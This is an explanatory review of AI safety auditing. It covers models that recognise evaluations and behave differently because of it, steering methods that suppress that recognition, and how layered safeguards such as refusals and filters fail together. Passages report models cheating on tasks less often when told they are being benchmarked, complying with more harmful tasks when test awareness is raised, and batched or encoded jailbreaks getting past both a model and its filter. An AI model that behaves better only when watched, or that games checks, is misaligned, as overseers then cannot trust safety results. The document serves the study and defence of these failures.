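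Models appear to be recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. These are percentages of whole transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

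The simplest way to measure the effect is to change what the prompt reveals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the result comes from one task. The rate in real use may also differ from 34%, because the model may sometimes have recognised the test without the extra line.

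### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested by steering. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model whose behaviour outside tests they knew. They first trained it on documents describing a model that adds type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program uses) to Python code only during evaluations. Other documents taught it that a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings.

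The trained model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in deployment, even though the researchers had calculated the steering vector from the model before this training. The vector therefore affected a general representation of being tested, not just the trained habit. This is the clearest evidence that steering can reveal deployment behaviour. But the behaviour was harmless and deliberately trained, and awareness that develops during ordinary training might be harder to suppress.

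Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied the awareness of being tested that three open models already had. They collected passages in which the models' written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and trained a classifier to separate the activations for these passages from those for ordinary reasoning. They then edited the weights most closely aligned with the classifier's direction to increase or reduce this awareness. The table shows the percentage of 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university, that each model carried out.

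| Model | Unedited | Awareness reduced | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

Only Qwen3 fits the usual worry that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. The other two carried out more harmful tasks when the edits increased their awareness of being tested, perhaps because the tasks then seemed to have no real consequences. A test that these two models recognise could therefore make them look less safe than they are.

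The edits themselves may have caused some of these changes. Abdelnabi and Salem's main results don't include random edits of the same size for comparison. They also allowed edits up to five times as strong for reducing awareness as for increasing it. They counted any non-empty tool call as carrying out the task, which may have included some poor or incomplete attempts. On another set of 100 harmful requests, the edits that reduced awareness eliminated all mention of a test from the reasoning, but the judge recorded no significant change in compliance.

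The differences between models may also arise because "awareness" covers several things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that the model's ability to follow instructions is being tested from reasoning that its boundaries are being tested. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind than with the second. Inserting such reasoning into responses that had not mentioned a test changed compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. An intervention that halves mentions of testing could therefore make a model look safer or less safe, depending on which kind it removes.

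Anthropic's experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview did include controls. The researchers calculated three vectors from matched pairs of prompts, which contrasted recognising a test with not recognising one, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. The control vectors came from similar pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers subtracted each vector at about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

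Anthropic reports that subtracting the awareness vectors reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still behaved better on average than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Anthropic shows these effects in charts but does not give the exact scores.

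### Deployment behaviour or a new artefact?

The controls make it unlikely that disturbing the activations caused the whole increase, but they don't show that the awareness vectors changed only awareness. A vector calculated from prompts about tests and monitoring may also encode information about danger or rules, and subtracting it could weaken refusal directly.

Other experiments suggest this is a serious possibility. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four methods from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only the method based on the contrast between fiction and reality worked on this model, and its vector changed harmfulness as well as evaluation awareness. A new vector reduced harm at every strength, whether it raised or lowered awareness. If awareness alone had determined the model's harmfulness, raising and lowering it should have had opposite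 effects.

In tests by Li and colleagues, vectors for unrelated traits also made models refuse more harmless requests. An auditor who sees more harmful answers after suppressing awareness should therefore check whether the model has also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) offers a method for removing the part of a steering vector that weakens safety while keeping its intended effect. This could be useful when a company steers a product's style, but in an audit of evaluation awareness it might remove the effect that the auditor wants to measure. If a model refuses because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition with a vector ought to reduce refusals, and a method that restores them would make the model look safe again.

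Auditors also need to check that the vector has the intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that a vector that detects a concept very well can produce the opposite behaviour when used for steering. If the model mentions being tested less often, that is only weak evidence that the vector worked, because the model may still recognise the test without saying so.

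A better check would be to apply the same steering to ordinary use, where the model shows little sign of recognising a test.

| | Without steering | With awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Test that the model recognises | test behaviour | should move towards deployment behaviour |
| Ordinary use | deployment behaviour | should stay the same |

If steering also makes the model more harmful in ordinary use, at least some of its effect is an artefact of the steering itself. Hua and colleagues could compare the steered model with deployment behaviour because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests and in deployment. The comparison is harder for dangerous requests, since auditors may have few examples from real use.

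Steering is therefore better suited to finding possible failures than to estimating how often they occur in deployment. When a steered model fails, the auditor can try to reproduce the failure without steering, using a prompt that the model is less likely to recognise as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests making the task plausible, which affected recognition more than the realism of the scenario did, and removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking, which eliminated test awareness even in capable models.

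## Do several safeguards fail together?

Safeguards can easily fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates can badly understate the risk. Developers often add other safeguards to a model's own refusals, such as separate filters for prompts and answers. A harmful request then succeeds only if every safeguard misses it, but a single perturbation is enough if it defeats them all.

Kim and colleagues' batch attack weakened both the models' own refusals and a filter, Llama Guard 4. The separate failure rates don't show how often both protections failed on the same question. If, on one set of batched questions, a model answered 52% and the filter missed 73%, both could have failed on anywhere from 25% to 52% of the set. Multiplying the two rates gives 38%, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

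### Shared causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have several pumps and generators for the same job, so that the plant stays safe if one fails. In a common-cause failure, several such protections fail from a single cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are especially likely to fail this way, usually because they have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Analysts call these shared features coupling factors.

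*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an NRC example of a pump that failed because of humidity. Maintenance workers had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and a steam leak later made the room humid. If the same workers had also failed to properly seal the cabinet of a second pump in that room, the leak could have disabled both pumps. Their shared maintenance and location would be the coupling factors.

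The failure also needed both an unsealed cabinet and steam. An unsealed cabinet does no visible harm in a dry room, and a properly sealed one should keep steam out. A common cause can therefore itself be an interaction between conditions, which testing one change at a time would miss.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure gives every layer the same failure probability, Q. A fraction of that probability, β, comes from a cause that defeats all the layers at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each layer independently. For two layers,

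probability that both fail = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and a shared cause accounts for a tenth of those misses, so Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Separate causes defeat both layers with probability 0.09², or 0.0081. The shared cause adds 0.01, for a total of 0.0181, compared with 0.01 if the layers failed independently.

The difference grows rapidly as the developer adds layers.

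| Layers | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0140 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

With β = 0.1, going from three layers to ten barely helps, because the shared cause still makes them all fail 1% of the time. Halving β halves that rate. A developer with three layers may therefore gain more from making them less alike than from adding a fourth.

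### Estimating the shared part

A real cause may disable two pumps out of four, which the beta-factor model can't represent. The alpha-factor model gives each number of failed components its own parameter:

α_k = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events)

Suppose a plant operator records 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 events, two pumps failed in 4 events, and all three failed in 1 event. Then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.04 and α₃ = 0.01.

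Idaho National Laboratory estimates these parameters from a database of failures at US plants. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes the process. Two analysts check the classification of each event, and other experts review it. The analysts consider how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures occurred and how likely they are to have shared a cause. They adjust events from groups of one size to estimate parameters for groups of another size. They then combine a starting estimate from industry-wide data with the records for a particular type of component.

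Even this large data collection leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, of which two were complete failures of a whole group. The decline is good for plants but makes the parameters harder to estimate. In a dataset that separates failures by cause, Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the estimates had an error factor (usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20. They consider estimates this uncertain to be effectively undetermined.

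How often components fail together also depends on the cause. For two components under extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a water intake, about 22% of failure events disable both, compared with an average of about 2% across all causes. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts shouldn't treat these environmental failures as random, because they follow directly from the event that stressed the plant.

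A jailbreak resembles extreme stress more than ordinary wear, because the attacker chooses an input that is hard to handle and every layer may have to process it. An estimate of β from ordinary chatbot traffic could therefore be far too low for attacks.

### Programs written separately

Spare copies of a program do not protect against a programming error, because every copy contains it. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that the majority of the programs give. Its supporters expected separate teams to make mostly different mistakes.

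*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that earlier researchers had tested extensively.

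The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle between the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs from both universities shared faults, so teaching at one university can't explain them.

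Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently only for this one problem, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of the method, and several former students blamed the result on casual development and inadequate testing. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't test independence, and the six-program study had not reported how often its programs failed together. They also cited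 a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one their critics recommended and also rejected independence.

Redundancy still helped a lot. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average system of three failed on 0.004%, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

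People are asking this question again because language models can write extra versions of a program with little effort. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions written to the same specification. If one model writes them all, that common source could make them fail together. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions did not have this coupling factor, because a different programmer wrote each one.

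### Why separate layers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that differences in how hard inputs are can be enough to cause joint failures, even without a shared fault or any contact between the teams.

They imagine choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

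probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that practically never occur. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

Suppose 10% of requests are hard. A safeguard misses each hard request with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01.

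| Requests | Share of requests | One layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 0.91 | 0.8281 |
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| All | 100% | 0.10 | 0.083 |

Each layer fails on 10% of requests, so if failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. The actual rate is about 8.3%, because the probability of failure varies across requests, with a variance of about 0.073. If one layer has failed, the request was probably a hard one, and the other layer fails about 83% of the time. An attacker who sends only hard requests will also defeat both layers about 83% of the time.

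Adding layers keeps helping in this example, but slowly. With ten layers, all ten fail on about 3.9% of requests. Majority voting, which an auditor might use to combine several judge models, hardly helps. A majority of three fails on 9.8% of requests, and the failure rate of larger panels rises back towards 10%, because most of their members fail on the hard requests.

Eckhardt and Lee use an invented distribution of difficulty to show how much it can matter that some inputs are harder than others. The average program in their example fails on 0.02% of inputs. If programs failed independently, five of them voting together would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When difficulty varies, it takes 17.

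Their formula describes the average over randomly chosen pairs. A particular pair can do better. Two safeguards that fail on entirely different requests never fail together, so a developer has a reason to choose layers with different weaknesses. However, a stack that blocks a request if any layer flags it also blocks more harmless requests. If ten layers each block 2% of harmless requests independently, the stack blocks about 18% of them.

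### Seven ways to align a model

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether AI safety techniques share weaknesses. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, conditions that give a technique a real chance of failing.

RLHF trains a model with feedback from people, RLAIF with feedback from another AI model, and weak-to-strong generalisation with feedback from a less capable supervisor. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a new AI learns from the results. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations, as steering does. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

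| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models become deceptive early in training | 4 | 0 |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

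RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of those six. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to current training. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the training process the techniques share. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

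Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis highly exploratory. They ran no experiments and left out monitoring and safety evaluations. Their text contradicts their table in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as free of both. Even a correct table wouldn't give the probability of joint failure. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it identifies conditions that may be hard for several techniques, but not how hard they are or how often they occur.

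### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of language models choose the same answer to exam-style questions when both are wrong. With four options, two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

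More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two weak safeguards with two strong ones could therefore reduce each safeguard's failure rate by more than it reduces the rate at which both fail together. However, where the answer key was wrong, accurate models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count them both as wrong, so the link between accuracy and correlation may be weaker than it looks.

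In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote included weaker models, which may explain part of the gap. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Independent errors would produce this on only 0.003% of questions, even if every model were wrong half the time.

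The 1.6% figure is more relevant to a stack in which any layer can block a request, because such a stack fails only when every layer fails. But these models answered legal questions rather than detecting harmful requests. The results make independence a poor default assumption for safeguards built from language models, but they don't provide a value of β for any real stack.

### Listing what the safeguards share

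An auditor can begin, as nuclear analysts do, by listing the coupling factors. For each layer, the auditor needs to know which model it started from, what data it was trained on, who maintains it and how the developer measured its performance. Any answer that two layers share is a coupling factor.

| Coupling factor | How it could cause a joint failure |
|---|---|
| Base model | The chatbot and its filter come from the same model and misread the same disguised request |
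| Training data | Neither layer saw harmful requests in a particular language |
| Judge | One judge model chose the training examples for both layers, and both learned its mistakes |
| Input processing | Both layers use the same software to split text, and unusual characters confuse it |
| Maintenance | One update or changed setting weakens both layers |

Backup components inside one model share every coupling factor in the table, so they are the least independent kind of redundancy. Buying a filter from another company removes some of these factors, but a different supplier doesn't guarantee different mistakes, as the Google and Writer models show. Companies may also train on much of the same public text. An outside auditor may be unable to find out whether they did, and should then list shared training text as unknown rather than assume it is absent.

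The nuclear database allows only one cause code per event, although the pump failure in the humid room had at least two causes. Wishart and colleagues found that some events had one code in the record of the joint failure and a different one in the records of the individual components. An auditor should therefore record every coupling factor that could have contributed to a joint failure, and every perturbation present.

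### Measuring joint failures

The list only suggests where joint failures might come from. To measure them, the auditor has to send the same requests to every layer and record each result. In normal use, a request blocked by a filter never reaches the model, so the auditor needs a version of the filter that records its decisions without blocking anything. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests give these results.

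| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the request | 860 | 40 |
| Filter misses the request | 40 | 60 |

Each layer fails on 100 requests, or 10%. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail on about ten requests, but both fail on 60. The model answers 60% of the requests that the filter misses and only 4% of those it flags. These figures give a β of about 0.58 in the beta-factor model.

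The number of filter misses determines how precise the 60% is. With 100 misses, its 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69%, which easily rules out the 10% expected under independence. If the filter missed only 1% of requests, 1,000 requests would give about ten misses, and the auditor would need many more requests. Filters usually take less computation than chatbots, so the auditor could run many requests through the filter and send only the misses to the model. This would measure how often the model fails when the filter has failed, but not how often it fails on requests the filter caught.

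*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares language models using another measure of overlap, the number of items both models get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. In the example, this is 60/140, or 43%. Independent layers with the same failure rates would score about 5%, but two independent layers that each failed half the time would score 33%, so the score is hard to interpret without each layer's failure rate. The paper also measures how often two models give the same wrong label when both are wrong. This is useful for tasks with many labels, but two safeguards that can only label a harmful request safe or unsafe will always agree when both are wrong.

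To find the cause of joint failures, the auditor can sort the results by perturbation. Suppose half of all requests are translated, half are wrapped in a story, and a quarter are both. Each layer fails on 40% of the requests with both changes and never fails on the others. On any given request, the layers fail independently of each other.

| Requests compared | One layer fails | Both layers fail | Expected if independent |
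|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Translated | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Translated and in a story | 40% | 16% | 16% |

Grouping requests only by whether they were translated explains just part of the excess joint failures. The excess disappears among requests with both changes, so the combination is the shared cause. An auditor who grouped requests only by single perturbations might wrongly attribute the remaining excess to the layers' common base model.

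If joint failures are still too common among requests with the same perturbations, the layers may share another weakness, or some requests may be harder than others. The auditor can test a suspected coupling factor by changing it. For example, they could replace a filter built on the chatbot's base model with an equally accurate one built on another model, then send the same requests again. If the new filter misses about as many requests as the old one but the chatbot answers fewer of those it misses, the shared base model probably contributed to the joint failures.

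An audit can miss cases where the filter and the chatbot both fail if the filter and the judge come from the same model. If the judge can't read encoded answers, it can mark harmful ones as safe, and the filter may miss encoded requests for the same reason. Replacing the filter won't reveal these failures while the judge stays the same, so people need to label some of the answers that the judge marked as safe.

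## What can be concluded about combinations that were never tested?

An auditor can put an upper limit on how often untested combinations cause failures in ordinary use, but that limit doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the combination. Some methods can estimate risks too rare to appear in the tests, but each relies on an assumption that might not hold for a rare combination.

### The rule of three

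Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. As with repeated attempts at one request, the chance of no failures in N independent conversations is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N clean tests, the auditor can report a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of N clean tests would be less than 5%. For 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is 30 failures per million.

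If an auditor samples conversations at random and finds no failures, the result puts an upper bound on the overall failure rate. The auditor doesn't need a list of conditions to do this, so the bound includes combinations that nobody thought of. But it holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled, and it can leave room for many failures. Suppose a failure occurs whenever four conditions coincide, and each is present independently in 5% of conversations. All four coincide in 0.05⁴ of conversations, or 6.25 per million. A sample of 100,000 contains 0.625 such conversations on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.625), or about 54%. In that case the auditor would correctly report, with 95% confidence, a rate below 30 per million, yet a billion conversations would contain about 6,250 failures.

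If the conditions are correlated, the figure can be much higher or lower. If two of them never occur together, the failure never happens. But suppose 1% of conversations come from an app in which each condition is present 90% of the time, and the conditions are rarer elsewhere, so that each still has an overall rate of 5%. If the conditions are independent within the app and within the remaining conversations, all four coincide in about 6,600 conversations per million, roughly 1,000 times as many as if they were independent overall. An auditor whose sample included the app would almost certainly see the failure, but a bound based on a sample taken before the app launched would no longer hold.

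The bound does not apply to an attacker who can use the combination every time. Even an attacker who switches each of the four conditions on at random half the time would produce the combination 10,000 times as often as ordinary users do. Auditors who mix the conditions in the same way need only 47 tests for a 95% chance of including the combination, compared with about 480,000 ordinary conversations, but they have to know which conditions to mix.

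### Demonstrating very low failure rates

Engineers who build aircraft software have faced this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

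Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing a chatbot is easier in some ways, because auditors can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for real users. But they would still need three billion conversations without a failure to bound the failure rate at one per billion, and a judge model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those conversations would produce three million false alarms.

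Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that a long run without failures is weak evidence about a much longer one. If an auditor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after N clean tests, the chance that the next M are also clean is

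(N + 1) / (N + M + 1)

After 100,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 100,000 will all be clean is only about 1 in 2, and for the next billion it is about 1 in 10,000.

One reply is that auditors usually know something before they start. Suppose they have good reason to be 90% sure that a model doesn't have the four-condition failure described above. A clean sample of 100,000 conversations reduces the probability that the model has it from 10% to 5.6%, and a clean sample of a million reduces it to 0.02%. With the smaller sample, most of the confidence comes from the starting assumption, so the auditors need to justify that assumption. This is hard to do for a language model, because nobody can check it line by line against a specification.

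Knowing a system's structure can also help. Engineers sometimes pair a complex system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If the main system fails once in 10,000 uses and the engineers are 99% sure that the backup is faultless, the two fail together at most about once in a million uses, provided that a fault in the backup wouldn't make failures of the main system more likely. A fixed spending limit on an AI agent might be simple enough to serve as such a backup, but a filter built from another language model would not be, and it may share weaknesses with the model it protects.

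Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A long operating record makes this easier. The strictest level for continuously running functions in the international safety standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than one failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 300 million hours without a failure. The inputs during those hours must also have the same distribution as future inputs, which is hard to guarantee for a chatbot whose users keep finding new uses for it.

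### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Recording only whether a model failed discards useful information, because a request that the model refused may have come close to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests.

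Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. It assumes that the riskiest of n requests has an elicitation probability p(n) that follows

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

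| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ten.

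These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. They also never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

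The method's success on combinations depends on whether their parts already raise the risk. In the threshold model, each perturbation reduces the safety margin, so requests with two or three of the four necessary conditions would have higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and the forecast would rise. In the truth table, neither condition has any effect alone. Every request without the full combination would look equally safe, and the forecast would miss the jump in risk.

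### Estimating rare answers

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take thousands of answers to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

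To reduce the number of samples, the researchers used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. They steered each model against its refusal direction, collected answers from the steered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = (probability of the answer in the original model) / (probability in the steered model)

If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the steered model's answers estimates how often the original model would fail. Steering can therefore help to estimate the original model's failure rate, even though the steered model's own failure rate would be misleading.

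The method's estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. But the brute-force comparison used 10,000 answers per request, so it can't confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method also estimates.

In the same study, Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase. A very low estimate for one wording therefore does not justify a claim about its paraphrases, let alone about combinations of several changes.

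They then used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they divided the requests at random, so paraphrases of the same question could be in both groups. Predicting the risk of an unfamiliar combination would be a harder test.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this happens when the steered model rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original model could give. Most samples then miss those answers and the estimate is too low, but an occasional sample includes one with an enormous weight. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model and gives more of the computing budget to half-finished answers that look promising. *Rare Event Analysis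 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this area of research as in its infancy.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

These methods estimate how often a model gives a bad answer to a known request. An auditor checking untested combinations also needs to know how likely a dangerous input is. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to tiny language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the model would rank a particular next word as most likely. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these with about four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

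Some methods search for inputs that produce the target word and then reweight them. The simplest of these scores each word of the input separately, so it can fail if the output depends on an interaction between words, for example if the target appears only when the last two words match. A more complicated search, which scores the whole input, did worse than the simple one on the smallest model but better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this partly to interactions between words.

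Another method records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target word. With 65,000 inputs, there are about four billion combinations. The method doesn't need to find a dangerous input, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

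The search methods gave better estimates in these tests, but they can't work if dangerous inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

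Later work on the same models was less favourable to searching. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search methods often estimated the probabilities of the rarest words as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated these probabilities, especially for the rarest words.

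Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target word, then creates variations of them. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from word to word. Which method is better depends on which mistakes would do more harm. An auditor most worried about missing a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

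It may be possible to estimate the probability of a rare output without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how a network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples would need, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling would normally find no instances. The networks were simple and had random weights, and extending the method to trained networks, or to networks designed to make its estimates wrong, is an open problem. Wu and colleagues expect this to require information about how the network got its weights.

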